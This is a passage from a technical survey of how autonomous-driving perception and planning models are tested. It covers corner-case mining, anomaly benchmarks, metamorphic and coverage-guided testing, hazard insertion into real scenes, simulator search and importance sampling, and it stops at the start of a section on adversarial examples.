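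This left about 10 per cent of the scenes. People inspected them and kept 1,057, so roughly one flagged scene in a hundred contained a corner case by the project's criteria. Stricter thresholds would have left fewer scenes to inspect but, as Li and colleagues note, would also have lost more corner cases. Each step can discard something important. For example, if the segmentation network labels a boulder "terrain", the boulder is removed with the background.

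Comparing the outputs of two camera models can also reveal corner cases. If one model detects a cyclist and the other detects an empty lane, the frame is worth reviewing. This method doesn't need lidar, but models trained on the same images may make the same mistake, in which case the comparison won't flag the frame.

### Searching by description

Someone who knows which corner case to look for can search the recordings for it by name. Models trained on pairs of images and captions turn both images and text into lists of numbers, so that the list for a photograph of a tractor is close to the list for the word "tractor". The search software compares the query's list with the list for every stored image and returns the closest matches first.

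Embacher and colleagues measured how well this works for 90 rare classes, from wheelchairs to temporarily invalid road signs. Their annotators checked every image from 11 datasets by hand, so the benchmark also includes the objects that a search misses. Without further training, the best model scored a mean average precision of 14.27 per cent for text queries, where 100 per cent would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. By a second measure, a class with 100 relevant images would have about 18 of them in the first 100 results, averaging over all classes. Searching with example pictures worked less well, with a best score of 8.31 per cent.

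The errors show why such queries are difficult. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, a search for open bonnets returned cars with an open boot and door, and dirty windscreens were mistaken for fog. Small objects were especially hard to find, and the score for road signs was only 4 per cent. Training another model on the benchmark's labels raised its score from 9.14 to 12.06 per cent.

Other systems search for events. RefAV, which *SMc2f* describes, uses a language model to turn a request into a short program that filters the recorded paths of road users. It can find a cyclist cutting across a lane, but only if the perception software tracked the cyclist. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo searched logs covering millions of miles, using hand-written rules and language models that also process images. The resulting dataset has 11 categories, including construction zones, special vehicles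 and debris. One consists of difficult scenes that people chose by hand.

A language model can also help measure how unusual a scene is. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a model extracts the elements of each scene from its written description, and elements that appear in fewer descriptions score higher. People then checked the highest-ranking scenes and selected 1,000. This method cannot score objects that no description mentions.

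*nuReasoning* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate 30-second clips from 1 to 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed what the recording vehicle did, for example by making it brake or wait. This rule filters out harmless oddities, such as a strange statue beside the road, but also any hazard that the vehicle passed without reacting, which may be the kind of scene a tester most needs.

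A model can also miss hazards because of how the request is worded. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models short radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models almost always reported the second finding when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios, and the study is a single-author preprint, so the result is at most a reason for caution in video mining. A simple precaution is to follow each specific query with an open question about anything else that might be dangerous. In a trial with 24 scenarios, a separate check of this kind recovered every omitted finding.

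### Test sets with real images

To compare mining methods, researchers need images with the unusual objects already marked. The table describes the main sets, with details from Chan et al., Li et al., and Embacher et al.

| Test set | Contents | Construction | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | 2,239 images of small obstacles on German streets | Staged scenes, recorded with a setup like that of Cityscapes | Few scenes, clear weather, some labelling mistakes |
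| Fishyscapes | About 1,000 composite images, plus a selection from Lost and Found | Objects from the web pasted into Cityscapes images | Artificial composites; only 7 kinds of object in the real validation images |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | 100 images with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object | Photographs from the web | Small; objects are often large |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | 327 images with 31 kinds of obstacle | Objects photographed on roads, some at night or in snow | 8 different scenes |
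| CODA (2022) | 1,500 scenes with 5,937 objects in 34 classes | Selected from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE | Mostly cones and barriers; rare objects far too frequent |

Labelling choices affect the results. In Lost and Found, children and bicycles are labelled as anomalies although both appear in the Cityscapes training images, so a model that correctly recognises a child as a person loses points. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children and bicycles, and the faulty labels, for their own tests. They also built the two sets from 2021, which form the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, and kept the labels private so nobody could tune a method to them. The task in RoadAnomaly21 is to find objects outside the Cityscapes classes anywhere in the image, while RoadObstacle21 covers anything that blocks the road, known or unknown, because the boundary between a familiar and an unfamiliar vehicle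 is often unclear.

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the older datasets for their narrow range of conditions and adds a benchmark with more varied weather. Embacher and colleagues object that CODA's rare classes are often about ten times as frequent as in unselected driving data, so it can test a detector but not a search method. CODA's automatic selection may also have excluded some of the most difficult cases.

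Besides FPR95, the usual measure for these sets is average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation is the same as for object detectors, except that it counts pixels instead of boxes and uses the anomaly score the detector gives each pixel in place of a box's confidence.

AP depends heavily on how common the anomalies are. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 14 per cent on RoadAnomaly21 but 0.3 per cent on RoadObstacle21 and on the Fishyscapes images from Lost and Found. An AP of 70 per cent is therefore a much greater achievement on the last two.

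When CODA appeared in 2022, the best standard detector achieved an average recall of 12.8 per cent on it. More than 90 per cent of the objects in the dataset belonged to classes that common training sets lack. Li and colleagues report that the detectors also often missed unusual examples of familiar classes.

Recent methods do much better on the segmentation benchmarks, partly by using models that link images and text. In March, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reported an AP of 69.5 per cent on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, against 46.0 for the earlier method it built on. In July, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported 75.0 per cent on the same test, the highest of the methods it compared. On RoadAnomaly21, its method reached 92.8 per cent with an FPR95 of 2.9 per cent,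 about the same as the older method Maskomaly.

At that FPR95, about 85 per cent of the flagged pixels on RoadAnomaly21 are anomalous. If anomalous pixels were as rare as in RoadObstacle21, only 9 per cent of the flagged pixels would be anomalous at the same FPR95.

### Unknown objects in fog

Most of these benchmarks test one difficulty at a time. Schmidt and colleagues' foggy version of Lost and Found combines an unknown object with unfamiliar weather. It keeps the original labels and adds fog at three densities. The table shows how well U3HS and Prior2Former detected the obstacles, and how well the Gaussian mixture, using features from U3HS, recognised the fog. All figures are percentages except the fog density.

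| Fog density | U3HS, obstacles (AP / FPR95) | Prior2Former, obstacles (AP / FPR95) | Gaussian mixture, fog (FPR95 / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 / 26.1 | 66.6 / 16.8 | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7 / 45.4 | 67.6 / 16.0 | 92.3 / 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 / 43.8 | 68.2 / 15.3 | 84.6 / 70.3 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 / 40.8 | 69.6 / 17.6 | 47.8 / 88.2 |

Fog hardly affected Prior2Former, and its AP even rose slightly. For U3HS, the thinnest fog raised the false-positive rate from 26 to 45 per cent, and denser fog did not raise it further. But the mixture was barely better than guessing in the thinnest fog, so it would have given little warning that U3HS had become less reliable.

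This weakens Schmidt and colleagues' argument, based on familiar classes, that hard-to-detect fog does little harm. For unknown objects, at least one of the two networks was already much worse. The experiment uses one kind of artificial fog and two networks, so it cannot show which result is typical.

### False alarms when corner cases are rare

Even a detector with good benchmark scores raises mostly false alarms if corner cases are rare enough. Suppose a recording has one million frames, of which 100 are corner cases, and the detector has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It finds 95 of the 100 corner cases. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 999,900 frames, which is 49,995 false alarms. The share of correct alarms is

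95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2 per cent.

This is still useful for offline mining. Reviewers have to look at 50,090 frames instead of a million, which saves about 15,800 hours at one minute per frame. Among the flagged frames, one in 527 is a corner case, compared with one in 10,000 before. If that is still too many frames to review, the reviewers can start with the highest-scoring ones and stop when their budget runs out.

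The same detector would be unusable in the car. At ten frames a second, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Braking for each one would endanger the traffic behind, and a driver who received them as warnings would soon ignore them. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct. Even the 0.3 per cent that Schmidt and colleagues measured on ACDC would produce about 3,000 false alarms for the 95 correct ones. Combining several frames or sensors can remove some false alarms, but a sudden hazard leaves little time to wait for more frames.

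An FPR95 of 84 per cent, as in the thinnest fog on Cityscapes, hardly helps even offline, because reviewers would still have to look at about 840,000 of the million frames.

### Which unknown objects matter

A plastic bag and a concrete block can be equally unfamiliar to a model, but only the block justifies an emergency stop. A novelty score doesn't measure an object's weight or predict what it will do next, so test designers use simple rules in place of this information. CODA includes an object only if it blocks or is about to block a possible path of the vehicle. RoadObstacle21 treats everything on the road as an obstacle, including stuffed toys, which is safe but would make a car stop for many harmless objects.

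For segmentation, Breitenstein and colleagues proposed in *What Does Really Count?* to weight each wrong pixel by its relevance:

IoU_w = Σ TP / Σ (TP + w · (FP + FN)).

For a given class, TP counts the pixels the model labels correctly, FP those it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN those it misses. The weight w can differ from pixel to pixel. Suppose a model gets 6,750 pixels of a pedestrian right and 4,500 wrong. The ordinary IoU is 0.6. Giving the errors a weight of 2 lowers the score to 0.43, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.75.

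The weight combines five criteria: how many pedestrians and riders are nearby, how uncertain the model is, how unusual the location is for the predicted class, how soon the car would reach the object at 50 km/h, and how serious the confusion could be. Breitenstein and colleagues rate labelling a person as road as the most serious confusion, based on the severity and cost of injuries. They note that no generally accepted table of such ratings exists.

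In one test, they relabelled part of a person as road. The image's mean IoU was 60.7 per cent, close to the average for ordinary images, while its weighted score was 56.0 per cent. They also selected three images for each of six types of corner case. The weighted score was 5.1 points below the mean IoU when the whole setting had changed, 2.3 points below it for familiar objects in unusual numbers, and 0.3 points above it for unfamiliar objects. Three images per type are too few to rank the types, but the weighted score does reveal errors that an average over all pixels hides.

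This criterion works only on labelled recordings, because it needs the correct label of every pixel. It also gives errors less weight when the model is confident. If a network confidently labels a pedestrian as road, the error counts as less relevant, even though the planning software would get no signal that the label might be wrong.

### What mining cannot find

Most mining methods struggle to find confident errors. If a network misses a pedestrian on an ordinary crossing, its uncertainty may be low and the image's features may closely resemble those of the training images. Comparing the camera with lidar can reveal the error, but only if the lidar detects the pedestrian clearly enough and no later step discards the detection. Li and colleagues remove the lowest lidar points, partly to suppress small items such as tin cans and branches, so they could also remove a flat but dangerous object.

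Checking the frames that the software rejected takes a lot of work. By the same calculation as for failure-free miles, reviewers would have to inspect about 30,000 rejected frames without finding a corner case to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 is a corner case. That would show only that the rate is lower than it was before filtering in the example with a million frames. A developer who wants to know the recall of a mining method therefore needs a dataset that people have labelled completely, like the one Embacher and colleagues used.

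No search can find a situation that the fleet never recorded. A text query for an overturned lorry returns a ranked list of the closest matches even if no image shows one, and only a person checking the results will notice. In the roughly 345,000 training and validation images of *SearchAD*, 30 of the 90 classes appear in fewer than 250 images each, and some in fewer than 50. A tester who needs a particular rare object at a particular distance, at night and in the car's path, may find no example. Existing recordings contain few hazards that a tester can control, so *ExceptionDrive* edits hazards into real street scenes.

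## Producing corner cases by altering recordings and searching simulators

A tester whose fleet never recorded a hazard can add the hazard to an existing recording or build the whole scene in a simulator. Nobody has labelled the altered recording, so the tester has to work out what the perception system should detect in it. A simulator provides the correct answer, but it allows far more scenes than any computer can run, so the tester has to choose which ones to try. A failure found by either method matters only if it could also happen on a real road.

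### Checking an altered image without a new label

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate instead of checking each against a known answer. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving models in synthetic weather, explains it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program returns the same number with the opposite sign for −0.7. For a program p, a change f_I to the input and a matching change f_O to the output, the relation is

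p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i.

For a model that steers a car, f_I might add rain to the image. The road still bends the same way, so f_O leaves the steering angle unchanged.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) altered recorded camera images to test three models that compute a steering angle from such images. The models had come second, third and sixth in a public competition held by Udacity, an online education company. Tian and colleagues changed the images' brightness and contrast, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added fog and rain with photo-editing filters.

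Demanding exactly the same angle would flag many harmless differences, so they allowed an error in proportion to the one that the model makes on unaltered images:

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

Here θ̂ is the angle in the human label, θ_t is the model's angle for the altered image, MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. This compares the model's output with a label rather than with another output, but the altered copies reuse the original image's label, so thousands of them need no further labelling.

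The test's tolerance is generous. One of the models has a mean squared error of 0.06 on the paper's scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so with λ = 5 the test accepts an error of up to √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. The number of reported failures depends heavily on λ. As λ rises from 1 to 10, the number falls from 9,018 to 2,801 in fog and from 6,133 to 63 in rain.

At λ = 5, the three models together produced 6,339 failures. Tian and colleagues checked them and judged 130 to be false alarms. But 4,112 of the failures came from one model in fog and may well have a single cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) supports counting such errors together. The study took images that a classifier had misread, grouped them by similarity, and retrained the classifier on most of one group at a time. Averaged over ten groups, the retrained classifier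 got 67 per cent of the remaining images in that group right, but only 28 per cent of those in the other groups. The number of failing images is therefore a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses a model has.

Metamorphic relations must also allow for appropriate changes in driving. Rain should not change the steering angle, but it should lower the speed, so a test that required unchanged driving would penalise a cautious car. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem because their models only steered. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports the objection that filters like theirs cannot simulate complex weather, and Tian and colleagues concede that their images may be impossible to reproduce in reality because of the sun's position and the size of the raindrops. *DeepRoad* instead uses a generative network to redraw whole street scenes in rain or snow.

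Tian and colleagues retrained one model with two thirds of the images altered to look foggy or rainy and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on the rainy ones. Since the training and test images came from the same recording and filters, the experiment doesn't show how the model would do in real fog.

### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests execute. This works poorly for neural networks, whose code is the same whatever they have learned. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons, the network's small computing units. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

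neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons.

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold that the tester sets. In one of the steering models in *DeepTest*, 100 original images activated 658 of 1,427 neurons, or 46 per cent.

Pei and colleagues used the measure to generate tests. Their software takes an ordinary image and several models trained for the same task, then changes the image step by step so that the models disagree and more neurons become active. Disagreement reveals errors without the need for a label, as in the comparison of two camera models on recorded frames. In their best-known example, a steering model correctly turns left in one image but turns right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker copy. The software took about a second on a laptop to find each failure in tests on 15 models, including some that detect malicious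 software.

Tian and colleagues used coverage to choose combinations of alterations. From the same 100 images, their guided search made 254 new ones that raised coverage to 88 per cent, while unguided alteration made 7,000 and reached 75 per cent. Higher coverage is useful only if it means that more failures are found.

Most later evidence is against that. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight models, two of them steering models, and compared coverage with the share of images that made the model err. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* counted each group of similar errors as one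 fault. Across four small image classifiers and five sizes of test set, coverage correlated significantly with the number of faults in only two of 20 cases. A measure of how varied the images were did better, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39, and it needs no access to the inside of the model.

According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the early methods searched for errors and for coverage at the same time, and the search for errors was probably why coverage looked promising at first.

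The case against coverage is incomplete, though, because Harel-Canada and colleagues counted only errors caused by adversarial changes to the image. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that most of this research does the same and hardly examines ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. They also argue that coverage and fault finding are different goals. A test set of only night scenes might expose many failures and still leave daytime driving untested. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that tests chosen for coverage find fewer defects than tests that follow the model's gradients, but that retraining on the gradient-based tests doesn't repair the defects that the coverage-based ones find. Coverage may therefore help reveal what a test set leaves out, but none of these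 results justifies treating high coverage as evidence that a driving model is safe.

### Standard sets of corrupted recordings

Developers can't compare results if each simulates fog differently. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) therefore fixed 15 kinds of image corruption, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital faults), each at five levels of severity. Developers may not train on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector handles corruptions it has never seen. They can use four other corruptions to tune their models.

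Dong and colleagues extended the idea to lidar in 2023. They designed 27 common corruptions and applied them to three public driving datasets to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, according to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). *RoboFusion* (2024), which uses KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, notes that Dong and colleagues corrupted only the validation data. KITTI's validation data consists of 3,769 front camera images, each paired with a lidar scan. The nuScenes validation data consists of 150 driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar.

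The usual score on KITTI-C is the average precision for cars at moderate difficulty, while nuScenes-C uses mAP over ten classes. These benchmarks are most informative when detectors perform almost equally well in good conditions. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), four detectors score between 87.81 and 88.11 per cent on clean KITTI data. That 0.3-point range is too small to justify choosing one over another, so a 20-point difference in snow would be a much better basis for the choice.

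Averages can hide such a difference. A detector that loses 54 points under one corruption and nothing under the other 26 loses only 2 points on average. If a car will drive in that condition, its score there matters far more than the average. The benchmarks also cover only faults that arise without deliberate interference. In *ATLAS*, a benchmark of attacks on lidar, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) list weather, sensor noise and missing beams as typical of the three sets, and note that deliberate manipulation is largely absent.

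### Inserting a hazard into a real scene

A corrupted recording contains the same road users as the original. *ExceptionDrive*, published in September 2026, adds new hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian who steps out from behind something. It tests planners, which here are models that take sensor data and return a path for the car to follow. Each planner processes the original and edited scenes with the same settings and driving command, so a change in its path should be due to the hazard.

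It was built from 850 nuScenes scenes and 21 kinds of hazard, which give 17,850 combinations. A model that processes images and text checked whether each hazard suited its scene (a hazard at a junction needs a junction, for example) and kept 3,446 combinations. An image editor then inserted the hazards, and a second automated check left 3,181 pairs. People inspected a random sample of 168 pairs and accepted 163. At that rate, about 95 of all the pairs would be faulty, too few to explain the results below.

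The human driver's recorded path is no longer a valid answer once it leads through a hole in the road. *ExceptionDrive* therefore marks a four-sided hazard region on the ground and checks whether the area that the car would sweep along its planned path touches that region. The unsafe rate is the share of scenes in which it does. A second score, hazard clearance compliance (HCC), also counts how much room the car leaves:

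HCC = average of (1 − u) · min(d / d_safe, 1).

u is 1 if the path enters the region and 0 if it doesn't, d is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and d_safe is the required distance. A path that leaves half the required distance scores 0.5, and a path through the region scores 0.

The last column of the table shows the average clearance in scenes where the planner stays out of the region. This figure is not one of the published scores, but equals the HCC divided by those scenes' share of the total.

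| Planner | Unsafe rate (%) | HCC (%) | Share of required clearance when outside the region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11 | 21.03 | 96 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92 | 19.64 | 93 |
| LightEMMA | 79.51 | 18.66 | 91 |
| VAD | 80.26 | 13.89 | 70 |
| AutoVLA | 81.93 | 10.37 | 57 |
| OmniDrive | 83.36 | 9.52 | 57 |
| DrivoR | 92.13 | 4.86 | 62 |

Each of the seven planners drives into the hazard in more than three quarters of the scenes. When they stay out, ST-P3 usually leaves nearly all the room it should, while AutoVLA and OmniDrive leave little more than half. Impromptu VLA changes its path the most, by 2.2 metres on average, but still drives into the hazard in 79 per cent of scenes.

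These figures are alarming, but they are not crash rates. The test is open-loop, so a planner chooses a path once and can't correct it a moment later as it could on the road. The scenes may also be unfair to planners that use earlier frames, because if only the current frame shows the hazard, the hole in the road appears suddenly. The nuScenes training and validation sets together contain 850 scenes, the same number as above, so a planner trained on nuScenes may have learned from the unedited version of most of the test scenes, along with the human driver's path through them.

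*ExceptionDrive* also tested a simpler task, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, chose one of five strategies such as stopping or yielding. It chose an acceptable one in 52 per cent of cases. When another model first gave it a short written warning with the type of hazard and a suggested response, this rose to 71 per cent. At least some of the failures therefore seem to come from not recognising the hazard or its importance. Even with the warning, the model chose too bold an action in 29 per cent of the hazardous cases.

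### Searching a simulator

Simulators allow closed-loop tests. Kowol (2023) points out in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion* that the weather and time of day are also easy to change, and that simulated road users can break traffic rules without endangering anyone. Kowol ran the *A-Eye* experiment with human drivers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Other testers use software to search for corner cases.

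An automated search needs a scenario with adjustable parameters and a number that says how close each run came to an accident. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 20 metres ahead of the car. The parameters are the car's speed v, the state of the road, which determines the braking deceleration a, and the colour of the child's coat. The safety margin is the distance left between the stopped car and the child's path:

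m = 20 − v·t − v² / (2a).

A real simulator would render the images, run the driving software and measure the delay t before the brakes act. This example uses assumed values instead: t is 0.4 seconds, or 1.2 seconds if the coat matches the van's colour, and a is 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one.

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Road | Coat | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | dry | contrasting | 8.9 |
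| 2 | 13 | dry | contrasting | 2.7 |
| 3 | 13 | wet | contrasting | −2.1 |
| 4 | 10 | dry | same as van | 0.9 |
| 5 | 11 | dry | same as van | −1.8 |

The car ends up in the child's path in two runs, for different reasons. In run 3 it is driving too fast for a wet street with parked vans, and even if the brakes had acted instantly, it would have stopped only 3.1 metres short of the child's path. In run 5 the speed is moderate, and the car would have stopped 7 metres short if the child had worn a contrasting coat, so the cause is perception. A tester can tell these causes apart by repeating a failed run with one parameter changed.

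The objective also needs limits. If the search can move the child closer to the car, it will soon place her 5 metres in front of one travelling at 13 metres per second, too close for any driver to stop. A simple rule is to accept only scenes in which immediate braking would have prevented the collision.

Random sampling draws each set of parameters independently, so it doesn't use the results of earlier runs. But it is easy to spread over many computers and doesn't depend on guesses about where the failures are. If failures fill a millionth of the parameter space, it takes about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, by the same 3/r rule that applies to failure-free miles.

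Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to fit a statistical estimate of the margin for untried scenes. It then runs a scene where the estimate is low or very uncertain. After runs 1 and 4, the estimate would reflect the coat's effect, and the next run would probably use the same coat at a higher speed. The method suits slow simulators and scenarios with few parameters, since the estimate becomes unreliable when there are many.

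Evolutionary search keeps the scenes with the lowest margins, combines their parameters and makes small random changes. Combining the wet road and speed of run 3 with the coat of run 4 gives a margin of −12.5 metres. Evolutionary search usually needs more runs than Bayesian optimisation but works better with choices such as colours or types of vehicle. Tian and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, by Abdessalem and colleagues, that searched for failures of pedestrian warnings in scenes such as people moving in the dark.

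Adaptive stress testing searches for a sequence of events rather than one set of starting conditions. At each moment it chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log p(x_t), provided that the sequence ends in a failure.

Reinforcement learning, which improves a series of choices by trial and reward, is a common way to search a simulator for likely failures. Suppose one crash requires a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001, and another requires three independent disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each. The second crash has a probability of 0.008, so the search rewards it more, even though it involves more disturbances. This steers the search away from failures that require a very unlikely coincidence.

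Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program many slightly altered inputs and keep those that provoke new behaviour. DriveFuzz, a tool for testing driving software, alters whole traffic scenes, including the weather and the other road users. It chooses which scenes to alter further by looking for signs of bad driving, such as hard braking or a narrow miss, so it can guide its search before a crash occurs. The coverage-guided search in *DeepTest* works similarly on single images, but keeps those that activate new neurons.

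None of these methods is best in general. Random sampling is a necessary baseline, because a guided search that finds no more failures in the same number of runs isn't worth its complexity. Guided searches tend to return many versions of the first failure they find, such as a hundred scenes with a child in a white coat, so a fair comparison has to count distinct failures. One way is to group similar scenes, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* does with images.

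### From finding a failure to estimating its frequency

If a guided search crashes the car in 40 of 1,000 runs, the failure rate isn't 4 per cent, because the search picked those runs for their danger. To estimate a rate, a tester can draw scenes with the frequencies they have on the road and count. With n runs and a failure probability p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this gives the relative error:

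√((1 − p) / (n·p)) ≈ 1 / √(n·p) for small p.

For a relative error of 10 per cent, n·p must be 100, so the tester has to observe about a hundred failures. If p is 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million runs. At a minute each, one computer would need 19 years and a thousand computers about a week. For rarer failures even a large cluster is too slow.

Importance sampling reduces the number by running dangerous scenes more often than they occur and giving each less weight in the result. If f(x) is the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, then

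estimated p = (1/n) · Σ I(x) · f(x) / q(x),

where I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. A scene that the test includes 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth.

Suppose the child's coat matches the van in one scene in 1,000, the car then fails in 1 per cent of runs, and it never fails otherwise. The failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The tester now uses a matching coat in half of all runs. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and 0.5 per cent of runs fail. The variance of a single run's contribution is

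0.005 × 0.002² − 0.00001² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸,

which is about 200 times p². For a relative error of 10 per cent, the variance divided by n·p² must be 0.01, so n is about 20,000. That is 500 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

The saving depends on the tester having found the dangerous scenes beforehand. Suppose the car also fails in 2 of 100,000 scenes with a contrasting coat, for an unforeseen reason. The true failure probability is then about 3 in 100,000. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs have a contrasting coat, and the chance that none of them fails is 82 per cent. If none fails, the tester reports 1 in 100,000, a third of the true value, with a calculated error of only 10 per cent. If one does fail, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 11 in 100,000, nearly four times the true value. A single failed run with a large weight is therefore a warning that the tester has neglected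 part of the problem, but the tester gets no such warning when none of these runs fails. Testers commonly guard against this by reserving a share of the runs for plain random sampling and repeating the estimate with a different q.

Any error in f also carries over to the estimate. If coats match vans three times as often as the tester assumed, the true rate of that failure is three times the estimate, and running more simulations won't correct this. Some frequencies, such as how often cars travel at a given speed or distance from each other, are easy to measure from recordings. How often a child steps out from behind a van is much harder to establish, and the estimate depends on it just as directly.

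### Generative simulators

Conventional simulators draw each scene from three-dimensional models that people designed. Generative simulators learn from recorded video what streets look like and how they change, then produce new video. *ExceptionDrive* groups these systems by whether the user supplies text, a layout of the road and its users, or their geometry. In 2025, Wayve, a British developer of driving software, presented GAIA-2, which generates video for several cameras at once. Its users can set the car's own movements, the positions of other road users, the weather and the type of road.

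A generative simulator's output usually looks much more like a recording than a conventional simulation does, but a test also requires accurate positions. If the car brakes, the next frames from every camera have to show the pedestrian at the correct distance. An error of a metre can determine whether the simulated car stops in time, even if no viewer would notice it. Conventional simulators get these distances right because they calculate positions, whereas a generative simulator has to learn to get them right.

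Common measures of realism don't check such distances. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which Harel-Canada and colleagues used for their test images, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. A low score means that the two sets are similar overall, but a particular scene may still break the laws of motion or cause a detector to make different errors than it would on the road. Human inspection is also limited. People accepted 163 of 168 images in *ExceptionDrive*, so the hazards looked right to them, but a planner might still react to faint traces of the editing. Testers can check for this by inserting something harmless in the same place. If the planner swerves just as much for a painted arrow as for a hole, it isn't swerving because of the hole.

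A generative simulator also has the least training data for rare scenes. If its training video contains a million ordinary lorries and three overturned ones, its rendering of an overturned lorry is largely guesswork. Such a scene can still usefully test whether the car stops for a large unknown object, but it is weaker evidence that the car would recognise a real overturned lorry.

### Whose failure is it?

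A failure in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the detector. Kowol gives two reasons to doubt simulated results: the simulated world looks unreal, and its road users move unnaturally. A detector trained on real streets may miss a simulated pedestrian because her skin looks like plastic. The opposite error is more dangerous. A simulated pedestrian who stands out from a plain background may be easier to detect than a real one, so a detector that would fail on the road may pass the test.

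How serious this is depends on which part of the system fails. Planning software works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which a simulator can supply exactly. If the planner receives a correct list and still turns into an oncoming car, the quality of the graphics doesn't matter, although the other driver's behaviour has to be plausible. A camera detector works from pixels, so the lighting, textures and lens matter. In the example with the parked van, the failure in run 3 would probably carry over to a real street, provided the braking figures are right. The failure in run 5 depends on how the simulator rendered a coat.

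Lidar is easier to simulate in one respect, because it mainly measures distance and a simulator can calculate where each beam meets a surface. It is harder to predict whether a pulse will return from black paint, wet asphalt or glass, and what rain or exhaust fumes will add to the point cloud. A simulated failure caused by an object's shape, or by too few beams reaching it, is therefore more credible than one that depends on weak reflections. Radar is harder to simulate than lidar, and Kowol used real recordings for his work on combining camera and radar because physically accurate radar data is difficult to synthesise.

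When a test combines sensors, their simulated or altered data must agree. If a tester inserts a concrete block into the camera image but leaves the lidar scan unchanged, the lidar data still show an empty road, so ignoring the block may be a reasonable response by a fusion system to the conflicting data. *ExceptionDrive* edits only the camera views, so its results apply most directly to planners that rely on cameras.

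The objection applies only partly to altered recordings, because most of each image is real and only the fog or the hazard is artificial. The paired design in *ExceptionDrive* also helps, because a fault shared by both versions of a scene cannot explain why a planner responds to them differently.

The best check on failures found entirely in simulation is to stage some of them with a real car on a closed track, using a dummy in place of the child. The tester should also stage scenes that the car passed in simulation, to learn how many real failures the simulator misses. Track tests are expensive, so samples are small. If 12 of 20 simulated failures recur on the track, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share that would recur runs from 36 to 81 per cent. This shows that the simulator finds real problems, but the estimate is far too imprecise for correcting a failure rate of 1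 in 100,000.

An easier way to check perception alone is to rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. If the detector misses the same pedestrians in both, the simulator reproduces at least those errors. Similar average scores are weaker evidence, because a detector can find 90 per cent of pedestrians in each version and still miss different ones.

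## Adversarial examples against cameras

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed deliberately for its effect on the model, whereas fog, a hole in the road or a child behind a van can occur without anyone intending it. The change can alter the image much less than fog or rain does. Testers who make such changes learn how badly a model can perform when the change is kept within a given limit, which random changes rarely reveal.

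### The worst allowed change

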